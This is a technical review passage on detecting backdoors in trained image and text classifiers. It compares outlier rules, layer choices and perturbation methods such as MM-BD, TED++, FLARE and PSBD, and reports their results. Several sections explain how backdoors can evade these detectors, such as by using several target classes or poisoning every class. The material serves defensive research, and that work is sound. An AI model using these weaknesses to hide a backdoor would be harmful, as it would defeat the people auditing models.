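Yang and colleagues tested the correction at the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a working attack. They ran each detector five times on each of ten networks, and counted a detection only if it named the right class. On CIFAR-10, the results for MM-BD were:

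| Networks | Poisoning rate | Correct without CSO | Correct with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Clean-label attack | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| BadNets with one source class | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |

The false alarm rate fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on a subset of TinyImageNet. These rates are uncertain because there were only ten clean networks per dataset. The benefit varied between detectors. When Yang and colleagues added CSO to Neural Cleanse, its false alarm rate rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 28% to 30%, and fell on TinyImageNet from 90% to a still high 72%.

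CSO works only if the trigger's features differ from the target class's natural ones. Yang and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the last convolutional layer, the similarity between triggered images and clean target-class images was 0.21 to 0.33 for six of eight attacks, and 0.58 and 0.63 for the other two. The attack with the highest similarity was the hardest to detect. MM-BD with CSO detected 36% of its backdoors, while MM-BD without CSO detected none.

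The tests also included two attacks designed to make triggered and clean representations alike. MM-BD alone detected 4% of the backdoors from the first attack and 0% from the second. Adding CSO raised these rates to 60% and 40%. The correction therefore makes a subtle target class easier to detect, but many backdoors still go undetected.

### Other outlier rules

MM-BD turns its class scores into a p-value instead of an anomaly index. It sets aside the largest score, r, and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other K − 1. If H(r) is the share of that distribution below r, then

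p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest score must lie above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution, and with 200 classes above the 99.97th. Unlike a fixed cut-off on the anomaly index, this rule allows for the largest ordinary score tending to be higher when there are more classes.

A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms on about 5% of clean networks. *MM-BD* reports false alarms on four of 30 clean networks for CIFAR-10, three of 30 for traffic signs, none of 30 for CIFAR-100 and none of ten for TinyImageNet. These counts are too small to show that the p-value is wrong, but it may be unreliable when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector fits the distribution to only nine scores, and leaving out the largest score of a clean network makes the fitted tail too short.

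*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes an earlier test that gets more scores by comparing every ordered pair of classes, which gives 90 scores for ten classes. It also uses a Gamma distribution, but allows others, such as the exponential.

Setting aside only one score can make the rule miss attacks with several target classes. In the invented example, a Gamma distribution fitted to the nine clean spreads gives the airplane class a p-value far below 0.001. With two targets, the second target's score is among the nine used for the fit and widens the fitted distribution. The p-value rises to about 0.06, and with three targets to about 0.15, so the rule misses both attacks. The median-based index still identifies the poisoned classes in both cases.

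In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) look for an unusually small score instead. For each class k, they calculate the smallest vector sₖ that, when added to the representations of a set of clean images, makes the network assign all of them to class k. They use the representation just before the class scores, where finding sₖ is a standard optimisation problem with a single best solution. A backdoor tends to pull the target class's boundary towards the other classes, so the target class should need a smaller vector.

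They convert the length of each vector into a z-score, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the lengths:

zₖ = (‖sₖ‖ − μ) / σ

A class is suspicious if its z-score is below −2.0 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, or below −3.5 on TinyImageNet. The rule named the right class for all six attacks on each dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | Lowest z-score, clean network | Lowest z-scores, six backdoored networks |
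|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

The gaps are wide, but these attacks poisoned 10% of the data, and one clean network per dataset is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. The threshold also depends on the dataset. A cut-off of −2.0 would have flagged the clean TinyImageNet network, and a defender with a single suspect model may have no clean network to test the cut-off on.

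An outlier also shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. With K classes, a z-score can be at most √(K − 1) from zero, which is 3 for CIFAR-10. If two of the ten classes are equally close targets, neither z-score can fall below −2, so the CIFAR-10 threshold misses both.

### Two classes, or a backdoor in every class

All these rules fail when there are only two classes. Suppose a clean class has a spread of 10 and a poisoned one has a spread of 30. The median is 20, both classes lie 10 away from it, and the MAD of their scores is zero, so the anomaly index is 0/0. The p-value rule would have to fit a distribution to a single score, and the two z-scores are always −1 and 1. With five or fewer classes, no z-score can fall below the threshold of −2.

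Poisoning every class can have a similar effect, because no class then stands out. In the last row of the example, the highest index is the same as for a clean network. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker might train a backdoor into each class to counter a detector that looks for outlying classes.

In either situation, the defender needs a standard that doesn't come from the other classes. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) derive one from how well small changes transfer between images. They find a minimal change that makes the network misclassify one clean image, then test whether the same change works on other images of that class. It usually doesn't in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the search can find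 a change close to the trigger, which works on nearly all of those images.

Their statistic, expected transferability, is the probability that a change found for one random image also works on another. Let a be the probability that the changes for two images each work on the other image, and b the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one of the two works, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. The statistic is therefore

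a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

The score exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual success is more likely than mutual failure. Xiang and colleagues use 1/2 as the threshold for every dataset and network.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on two-class problems with 20 clean images per class. Both classes were targets in 170 of the backdoored networks, and the method identified both in 163 of them. One version of the method searches for faint changes across the image and raised no false alarms on 145 clean networks. The other searches for patches and raised 14. They matched the version to the type of trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the type would have to run both and accept the false alarms of each.

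A fixed threshold on the score is simpler, but it works only if scores are comparable across models. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that answer with a class name, such as "positive" or "negative". It flags a model with fewer than five classes if the largest margin exceeds 0.9, and keeps MM-BD's p-value for models with five or more. The margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1.

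Without CSO, this threshold could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The best three-word phrases reached a margin of 0.999 in a backdoored film-review classifier and 0.997 in a clean one, because strongly positive words were enough to sway either model. Li and colleagues therefore penalise phrases that move a review's representation towards ordinary examples of the suspected target class.

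With this correction, a search over actual words identified the target in 77 of 80 backdoored models on a two-class sentiment task and raised no false alarms on ten clean models. Without the correction, the same search identified none of the targets and flagged all ten clean models. Results were similar for a larger model on a seven-class task, where the p-value applied, with 38 of 40 backdoored models detected and one false alarm on ten clean models.

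The correction can also suppress the trigger. In one test, where the trigger consisted of strongly positive words and the target class was "positive", Li and colleagues missed all ten backdoored models. But that backdoor was less stealthy, because other positive words often activated it too.

The threshold of 0.9 has only empirical support. Li and colleagues illustrate the choice with clean and backdoored versions of one model, whose margins are clearly separated. The same threshold also worked for three other models on the same task, with at most two false alarms in ten for the word search, but another task might need a different value.

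A defender with trusted images could also use channel shuffling to judge each class separately. The defender would divide the spread of the shifts for a class's training images by the spread for trusted images of the same class. A clean class should have a ratio near 1 however varied it is, and the ratio would still be informative if every class were poisoned. This extension is untested and would need far more than the ten images per class that CSO uses. The standard error of the trusted spread is about 24% with ten images and 5% with 200.

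Berta and colleagues use other networks to set the threshold. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority gives a company a clean dataset and pays it to train a model. The authority also trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some backdoored, and measures how far the company's model lies from the clean ones. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its backdoored ones. This method often separated clean and backdoored models completely, but the reference models require a clean dataset, which a defender who suspects the training data itself doesn't have.

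## Which layers to perturb or read

A defender using channel shuffling must choose which layers to shuffle and at which layer to measure the effect. Cai and colleagues shuffle the last few convolutional layers and measure the effect at the output of the last one. For detectors that read a network's activations without changing its weights, the defender only has to choose where to read them. Many of these detectors also use a layer near the end, but later experiments show that this is not always the best choice.

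### Shuffling the last few layers

Cai and colleagues chose the last layers because the trigger's sparse encoding is clearest there. When they varied how many layers the sensitivity curves covered, AUROC stayed high if the curves covered only the last several layers and gradually fell as they covered more. They attribute the drop to the target class's spread of shifts becoming mixed with those of the clean classes. In their plots, the target class's curve stood out most at its first few points, where the copy of the network had the fewest shuffled layers.

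The scoring rule may add to the problem, because it gives every point on the curve equal weight. Suppose the target class's curve lies 6, 5 and 4 away from the median at the first three points, and a typical clean curve lies 1 away at each. Their distance scores are 15 and 3. If further shuffling scrambles the images so much that every curve lies about 3 from the median, seven more points raise the scores to about 36 and 24. The target class's score falls from five times the clean class's to 1.5 times.

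When Cai and colleagues shuffle the tenth layer from the end, they also shuffle the nine layers after it. The experiment therefore does not show that early layers contain less evidence of the trigger, because the effect of reaching an earlier layer is confounded with the effect of shuffling more layers. Shuffling one layer at a time would separate the two.

The last four layers also make up a very different share of each network. AlexNet normally has five convolutional layers, while ResNet-20 has 19. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 0.997 with AlexNet and 1.000 with ResNet-20, so it doesn't seem to depend on using a particular fraction of the network.

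It is unclear whether the curves cover three shuffled layers or four, but the difference probably matters little, since Cai and colleagues report that the exact range of layers plays a minor role. Anyone reimplementing the method could use n = 1 to 4 and check whether leaving out n = 4 changes the detection result.

### Where clean and poisoned images differ most

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, examined whether the layer just before the class scores is the best one to read. They ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, each with two network designs. At every layer, they averaged the representations of some clean target-class images to get a centre, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the representations of other images matched the centre's direction.

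In the second half of the network, clean airplane images started moving towards the airplane centre before frog images stamped with the trigger did. The gap between them grew until the trigger took effect and pulled the stamped frogs towards the centre too, so it was largest at an intermediate layer, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. In one BadNets experiment on traffic signs, clean and stamped images had become similar again by the last layer before the classifier.

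A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this gap directly. Jebreel and colleagues instead estimate where it is from clean images alone. They find the layer in the second half of the network where the clean images' average similarity to their own centre rises most, and read that layer and the two before it. The following invented example uses a network with ten layers:

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
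|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplanes, average similarity | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Rise from the previous layer | – | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Stamped frog, similarity | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The largest rise is at layer 9, so the defender reads layers 7, 8 and 9. The gap between the airplanes and the stamped frog is largest at layer 8. The clean airplanes' similarities at the three layers add up to 2.18 on average, and the stamped frog's add up to 1.55. The detector flags an input whose total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the cut-off is 1.93 and the detector flags the frog. At layer 10 alone, the two similarities differ by only 0.02.

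The three chosen layers included the critical layer in every case except the WaNet attack on traffic signs with MobileNetV2, a compact network. In that case, the detector still caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged 6.49% of clean ones. Across the six attacks, it caught 98.09% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.34% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged 5.92% of clean ones.

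Jebreel and colleagues also ran their test on single layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of poisoned images the test caught for WaNet and for IAD, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. The false positive rate was below 2.3% throughout.

| Layers read | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00% | 78.65% |
| 7 | 68.82% | 88.81% |
| 8 | 98.08% | 99.65% |
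| 9 | 59.82% | 99.10% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 2.36% |
| The three chosen layers | 91.04% | 99.12% |

By their definition, layer 10 produces the class scores. The test fails there, as expected, because the network gives clean and poisoned images the same class. Moving back from layer 9 to layer 8 made a large difference for WaNet and almost none for IAD.

The choice of layer also affects other detectors. On traffic signs with MobileNetV2, activation clustering caught 0.3% of the BadNets images at the usual layer and 96.32% at the layers that Jebreel and colleagues selected. SCAn's detection rate rose from 46.05% to 86.19%. Both had slightly fewer false positives at the selected layers.

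A layer can contain evidence of the backdoor even when one detection method performs poorly there. On CIFAR-10, SCAn caught 98.55% of the WaNet images, with a false positive rate of 1.06%, using the usual layer before the class scores. The cosine test caught only 59.82% at the same layer. The clean and backdoored images were still separable, but similarity to a class centre separated them poorly.

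The distance measure also matters. When Jebreel and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with straight-line distance and set the cut-off at two standard deviations, detection of IAD images fell from 99.76% to 70.84%, with a similar false positive rate. They suggest that a representation's direction is more informative than its length. Channel shuffling measures the straight-line distance between the original and shuffled representations, so a defender could test whether cosine similarity works better.

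Jebreel and colleagues designed their detector to screen inputs to a deployed model, using about 100 clean images per class on CIFAR-10. A defender with only suspect training data could try to adapt it, though this is untested. In an all-to-one attack, all classes but one are clean, so the defender could locate the useful layers by finding the layer with the largest rise for each class and taking the median. Comparing images with a class centre would be harder, because if half of the airplane class is poisoned, for example, its centre lies between the clean and poisoned groups.

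### Following an input through all the layers

A detector can also follow an input through the whole network instead of choosing a single layer. TED (topological evolution dynamics) compares the input with a small set of clean images. At each layer, it sorts the clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one in the input's predicted class.

Suppose the defender has 50 clean images, five from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and ranks them by their distance from an input at four successive layers. For a real airplane, the nearest clean airplane might rank 2, 1, 1 and 1. For a frog stamped with the trigger, which the network classifies as an airplane, the nearest clean airplane might rank 3, 14, 9 and 1, because the stamped frog stays closer to frogs until the trigger takes effect.

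TED looks for sequences of ranks that don't fit the pattern of clean inputs. It uses principal component analysis to find the main ways the clean sequences vary, then tries to reconstruct a new sequence from those patterns. A large reconstruction error suggests a poisoned input.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this method. A poisoned input can lie far from every clean image and still have an airplane as its nearest neighbour, which gives it a rank of 1, the same as an ordinary airplane. This is more likely when the defender has few clean images, because the space between them is mostly empty.

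TED++ therefore also checks whether the nearest airplane is close enough. It defines a region called a tube around the clean images of each class. With five images per class and the default settings, it takes the three clean images of each class that are nearest to the input. The tube's radius is the largest distance between any two of these images that belong to the same class, and all classes share this radius. If the nearest clean airplane is further away than this, the input gets the worst rank, 50 in this example.

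Le and colleagues plotted how images moved through a ResNet-18 under one attack on CIFAR-10. Clean and poisoned images started close together, but most of the poisoned ones had drifted out of the tube by a later layer, even though TED still gave them the best rank. The two groups came together again by the end. This resembles the pattern Jebreel and colleagues found, in which the gap is largest before the network's final layers.

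The correction helped most when clean images were scarce. The table shows average AUROC values over nine attacks:

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED++ did not outperform TED against every attack. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against WaNet was 0.917, compared with 0.965 for TED. Overall, the results show that distance from clean images adds useful information to the ranks. Both methods read every layer, so comparing them doesn't show whether reading every layer is better than reading one well-chosen layer.

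### How FLARE combines the layers

FLARE, the method of Hou and colleagues, also reads the whole network, but it screens training data and needs no trusted images. Unlike activation clustering, it does not sort the images by label. It looks for one poisoned group in the entire dataset, in six steps:

1. **Train a network on the suspect data.** The defender passes every training image through this network and records the output of each convolutional layer.
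2. **Put the channels on a similar scale.** FLARE uses each channel's stored batch-normalisation mean μ and variance σ² to convert each activation a into the height of a normal distribution at that value, so typical activations get high values and unusual ones get low values.
3. **Keep the most unusual value in each channel.** For each image, FLARE takes the lowest converted value in every feature map. It joins these numbers across all layers into one long representation.
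4. **Compress and cluster the representations.** FLARE uses UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions and HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, to build a tree of clusters.
5. **Drop final layers until the clean images hold together.** If the larger group breaks up too easily, FLARE removes the last layer's numbers and repeats step 4. It keeps removing layers until the larger group is stable enough.
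6. **Choose the poisoned group.** FLARE divides the tree at its root into two groups and flags the more stable one.

The conversion in step 2 is

â = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Hou and colleagues print this formula without the square on (a − μ), which is needed to give both unusually large and unusually small activations low values. They also state that all converted values lie between 0 and 1, but the curve peaks above 1 when σ is below about 0.4. Leaving out the denominator would put every channel on the same scale from 0 to 1.

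Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an image produces the activations 0.1, −0.3 and 4 at three positions. The converted values are 0.397, 0.381 and 0.0001, and FLARE keeps 0.0001. An activation of −4 would give the same result. The method can therefore detect a trigger that makes a channel unusually active or unusually inactive, even if the trigger affects only one position.

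Keeping a value for each channel improved detection. When Hou and colleagues kept only the most unusual value in each layer, the share of all-to-one BadNets images caught fell from 100% to 94.90%. For ISSBA, an attack with a faint trigger that varies between images, the share fell from 99.98% to 88.32%.

Stability in steps 5 and 6 means how much the required density can rise after a group first appears before the group splits. HDBSCAN measures density as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring points. Suppose two groups first appear at a distance of 2, or a density of 0.5. If the clean group splits at a distance of 1.6, its stability is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. If the poisoned group stays together until a distance of 1, its stability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Hou and colleagues expect poisoned images to form the more stable group because these images share the trigger's features.

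HDBSCAN's usual stability measure adds up contributions from every member of a group, which favours large groups. FLARE measures only how long a group lasts, so a small poisoned group can score higher than a large clean one.

The final layers can interfere with this comparison because they separate classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. The clean images may then form ten compact groups instead of one, and some of these may look as stable as the poison. Removing the final layers reduces the differences between classes, and in one test it lowered the false positive rate from 20.15% to 0.00%.

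### How the separating layer changes with the attack

Hou and colleagues based FLARE on a comparison of layers in a ResNet-18. They plotted the representations of 2,000 random CIFAR-10 training images in two dimensions for different versions of the BadNets and WaNet attacks, with a poisoning rate of 10%.

Poisoned and clean images were visibly separate in early and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, with both all-to-all and untargeted BadNets. In all-to-all BadNets, the separation faded in deeper layers, so always reading the final layer would miss some of the clearest evidence. With all-to-all WaNet, the two groups showed little visible separation in most layers.

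These plots combine all the classes, which may exaggerate the problem for a defender who sorts the data by label. In an all-to-all attack, a stamped frog image labelled "horse" may lie close to real horses in a late layer. It would not cluster with stamped images from other classes, but it could still be distinguishable from the real horses. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer to separate such images almost perfectly in their experiment on handwritten digits.

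Sorting by label does not always solve the problem. When Hou and colleagues ran activation clustering against all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10, it caught 0.04% of the poisoned images and flagged 10.02% of the clean ones. FLARE caught all the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones.

Its results on CIFAR-10 were strong against all three types of attack:

| Type of attack | Attacks tested | Poisoned images caught | Highest false positive rate |
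|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 8 | 98.14% to 100% | 0.02% |
| All-to-all | 7 | 95.76% to 100% | 0.27% |
| Untargeted | 7 | 80.52% to 100% | 0.10% |

WaNet had the lowest detection rate in all three groups. In the untargeted version, FLARE missed about 974 of 5,000 poisoned images. These were too few, or too ineffective, to teach a working backdoor, since a new network trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of only 1.82%, compared with 2.47% for a network trained entirely on clean data.

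On TinyImageNet, FLARE caught between 93.68% and 100% of the poisoned images across ten attacks. It wrongly flagged 2.89% of images in the clean dataset, compared with 0.01% in clean CIFAR-10. The method always divides the data into two groups and flags one, so its false positive rate on clean data is low only if the flagged group is small.

FLARE also needs a threshold for deciding when the larger group is stable enough. Five attacks gave almost identical results with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.04, the false positive rate for a clean-label attack rose to 33.89%. At 0.05, the rate for all-to-all BadNets reached 40.67%. The default of 0.02 is well below 0.04, but a defender would not know whether the safe range is the same for another dataset.

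The extra computation is modest if the defender was going to train a network anyway. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,365 seconds, and extracting and clustering the representations took another 180 seconds.

The defender can also count the labels of the images FLARE flags after clustering to help identify a target class. In an all-to-one attack, almost all of these images should have the attacker's label, while in an all-to-all attack their labels should be spread across the classes.

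### Choosing layers in text classifiers

Late layers were more useful than early ones in experiments on language models. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) detects triggered inputs to models that classify short texts, such as film reviews. It uses the three layers that best separate the classes of clean texts and measures how far a new input lies from the clean data at those layers. It combines this distance with a measure of how the input's representation changes from layer to layer.

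To rank the layers, they use the Calinski–Harabasz score, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them. For N samples in K classes, it is

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (N − K)]

B is the sum of the squared distances from each sample's class mean to the overall mean, and W is the sum of the squared distances from each sample to its class mean. Suppose a layer represents two positive reviews as 1 and 3 and two negative ones as −1 and −3. B is 16, W is 4 and the score is 8. If another layer represents them as 4, 6, −4 and −6, B rises to 100 while W stays at 4, so the score is 50 and the detector selects that layer.

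Hu and colleagues compared this choice with using the first half of the layers, the last half, or all of them. The table gives AUROC values on film reviews, averaged over four attacks. BERT and BART are older language models with about a hundred million parameters each, and LLaMA 3B has about three billion.

| Layers used | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.790 | 0.663 | 0.767 |
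| All | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Last half | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.961 |
| Three chosen layers | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

Using the last half of the layers gave better detection than using the first half or all the layers in all 12 combinations of model and attack. The three chosen layers improved on the last half in 11 of the 12. The exception was an attack on LLaMA 3B that used a type of sentence structure as its trigger, where AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.929.

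Hu and colleagues prefer layers that separate the classes, while FLARE discards them. FLARE splits the dataset into two groups and needs clean images from all classes to fall into one of them, so differences between classes get in the way. Hu and colleagues compare each input with clean data at fixed layers, which doesn't require such a split. A defender who sorts training data by label has already removed most differences between classes, and so has less reason to discard the late layers than a defender using FLARE.

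### Where vision transformers process a trigger

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. Most designs add a class token, which gathers information from the patches and determines the prediction. A trigger can therefore be present in the patch tokens many layers before it affects the class token.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, traced this process in 12-layer networks. At each layer, they subtracted each clean image's representation from that of its triggered version and called the average difference the backdoor direction. They then tested whether adding this direction to the representations of clean images made the network assign them to the target class, and whether subtracting it from those of triggered images restored the correct class.

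In 33 networks with a working backdoor, Karayalçin and colleagues added the direction they had found to all the tokens at one selected layer, which sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, on average. Adding it only to the class token sent 67.6% there. Subtracting it from all the tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images. Removing it from the network's weights instead reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%, which shows that the backdoor depended on this direction.

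The layer at which the trigger reached the class token depended on the attack. Faint triggers spread over the image, such as WaNet's, reached the token earlier than fixed patch triggers. For one such spread-out attack, this began around layers 5 and 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a spread-out trigger in each image patch separately, but must detect different features in different positions and then combine them to recognise a fixed trigger.

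Two other transformer designs showed a similar difference. Changing the class token, or the average token in the design without one, worked only in the final few layers for BadNets but from around the middle of the network for WaNet.

A defender can't use this procedure to choose a layer, because it requires triggered and clean versions of the same images. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore also tried a check that needs only the weights. For each class, they took the final classifier's direction for that class and counted how many weight patterns in the early layers aligned strongly with it. They flagged a network if the highest class count was more than three standard deviations above the next highest.

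The check easily detected WaNet and BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. Its result was borderline for one other faint trigger, and it failed to detect patch triggers. A check limited to early layers can therefore detect some backdoors but would miss patches, the simplest kind.

### Reading a layer and perturbing one

Most of this evidence comes from reading layers. Jebreel et al., Le et al., Hou et al. and Hu et al. all measure representations without changing the network's weights. Karayalçin et al. also change activations, but they add a known trigger direction, which is very different from a random shuffle. Only Cai et al. vary the number of layers they shuffle.

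The two kinds of result are still related because, in a network without shortcut connections, everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's output. If a stamped frog and a real airplane have the same representation at layer 15, shuffling the layers after it will move both by the same distance. Shuffling the final layers can therefore help detect poisoned images only if their representations still differ from those of clean images when they reach those layers.

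This might help explain why channel shuffling did worse on traffic signs. Against BadNets with ResNet-20, Cai and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.880 on traffic signs and 1.000 on CIFAR-10. Jebreel and colleagues found that clean and poisoned traffic signs were poorly separated just before the classifier, but they used a different network and a smaller trigger. Taking both measurements on the same networks would test this explanation.

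Images that are easy to tell apart by reading a layer may still shift by the same amount when its weights are shuffled. In the earlier three-channel example, swapping the first and third weights moves an image by five times the difference between its first and third channels, so images with the channels (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3) both move by 10. Shuffling an early layer may also disturb every image so much that the trigger's own effect disappears, even if reading that layer would reveal the trigger.

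A better test would vary the shuffled layer and the measured layer separately. The defender would shuffle one layer at a time and record the shift at that layer and every later one. For the 19 convolutional layers of ResNet-20, this gives 190 combinations. The test needs only 19 passes per image through shuffled copies of the network and one through the original, because each pass produces the activations of all the later layers.

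Choosing the layers in advance, using networks with known backdoors, would be safer than testing every combination and picking the one with the most unusual class. If each of 190 independent tests had a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise an alarm on 85% of clean networks. The real tests would overlap, so the rate would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. The networks used to choose the layers should include several kinds of trigger, since layers that work well for a patch may work poorly for a warp.

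## Other ways to perturb a network and compare responses

Channel shuffling is one of several ways to disturb a trained network and check its responses for signs of a backdoor. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) switches off random activations. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) enlarges some of the network's parameters, and *ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) adds strong random noise at every layer. HTell, a method by Yu and colleagues, bypasses most of the network and feeds random vectors into its head.

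| Method | What the defender changes | What the defender measures | Verdict | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel shuffling | order of input channels in late layers | spread of representation shifts in each class | class and model | suspect training data |
| PSBD | activations, some set to zero | fall in confidence in the original prediction | sample | suspect training data, unlabelled clean images |
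| IBD-PSC | parameters in late layers | confidence that remains in the original prediction | sample | images to test, 100 labelled clean images |
| HTell | input to the head | average response of each class | model and class | reference models to set the threshold |
| ProP | activations in every layer, with added noise | how often each class wins | model and class | a threshold from known models |

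### Why plain dropout uncertainty was not enough

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's activations to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one feature, but PSBD applies it to the trained network.

Li and colleagues first tried Monte Carlo dropout, an established technique. It runs the same image through the network several times, with different activations dropped each time, and averages the class probabilities. The standard deviation of the predicted class's probability measures uncertainty. Since a trigger is a strong and easily learned cue, they expected poisoned images to have the lowest uncertainty.

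With dropout applied, poisoned images had lower uncertainty than clean ones for BadNets in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. For WaNet, the uncertainty of poisoned images sometimes matched or exceeded that of clean ones. For Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned and clean representations alike, poisoned images had slightly higher uncertainty than clean training images. Tripling the pixel values as well as applying dropout helped in some cases but narrowed the gap further for WaNet.

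The standard deviation misses a change common to every pass. Suppose a network gives a clean frog a 98% probability of being a frog. In three passes with dropout, it classifies the image as an airplane, with probabilities of 95%, 96% and 97%. The standard deviation is only 0.8 percentage points, so the network looks certain, even though dropout has changed its prediction. If the network still classifies a stamped frog as an airplane under dropout, with probabilities of 99%, 90% and 96%, the standard deviation is 3.7 points and the network looks less certain.

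### Measuring how far predictions move

Li and colleagues therefore compared each prediction made with dropout to the one made without it. They call a change in the predicted class a prediction shift, and they define the shift ratio as the share of dropout passes in which one occurs. In networks backdoored with BadNets and WaNet, a suitable dropout rate gave a shift ratio of about 0.8 for clean images and close to 0 for poisoned ones. Almost all the clean images whose predictions shifted were reclassified as the target class.

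They attribute this to "neuron bias", a tendency of some paths through the network to favour a particular class. A clean image of a frog normally has enough frog features to outweigh the bias. When dropout removes many of them, the network predicts the class the bias favours. A backdoor gives the network an especially strong path to the target class, and a stamped image still activates that path when dropout removes some of the image's features.

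As evidence, Li and colleagues compared the final feature maps of a clean image and its stamped version. The maps had little in common without dropout but were almost identical with it. This fits the explanation but does not show that the bias causes the shift.

A favourite class does not prove that a network is backdoored, because in a clean network about 60% of the clean training images that shifted also moved to a single class. On TinyImageNet, the favourite class in backdoored networks was usually not the target, although some images moved to the target. PSBD therefore evaluates individual images and does not identify the target class.

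Its score, prediction shift uncertainty, is the drop in confidence in the original prediction:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σ P_c(x; dropout pass i)

Here c is the class that the network predicts without dropout, P_c is its probability, and k is the number of passes, which is three in the experiments. If a clean frog image's frog probability is 0.98 without dropout and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 with it, the average with dropout is 0.10 and the score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. If a stamped frog image's airplane probability is 0.99 without dropout and 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95 with it, the score is 0.02, and low scores like this are suspicious.

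### Choosing the dropout rate and the threshold

Too little dropout leaves every prediction unchanged, and too much can change the predictions for poisoned images as well. The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they can't measure the shift ratio of those images directly. Li and colleagues instead use a reference set of clean validation images, equal in number to 5% of the training set. They look for a dropout rate at which the shift ratio of these clean images is near 0.8 and exceeds that of the whole training set by as much as possible.

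The difference between the two ratios can indicate stable poison. If 10% of the training images are poisoned and never shift, while clean images shift 80% of the time, the training set's ratio is 0.72, which is 0.08 below the validation ratio. At a 1% poisoning rate, the difference is only 0.008. Clean training images may also shift less than validation images because the network was trained on them, so a small difference is hard to interpret.

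The paper's dropout formula treats the rate as the probability of keeping an activation. But clean predictions shift more as the rate rises, so the experiments only make sense if the rate is the probability of removing one. Li and colleagues apply dropout in each residual block, after the shortcut rejoins the main path and before the activation function.

The alarm threshold is the 25th percentile of the clean validation scores, so a quarter of the validation images fall below it, and the defender should expect to lose a substantial share of clean training images too. The table shows average results over seven attacks. Six of them used the rate in the column heading, while Adaptive-Blend used 1% or 2% throughout.

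| Dataset | Poison caught / clean images flagged, 10% poison | Poison caught / clean images flagged, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 97.3% / 15.2% |
| Traffic signs | 95.5% / 19.2% | 93.7% / 18.9% |
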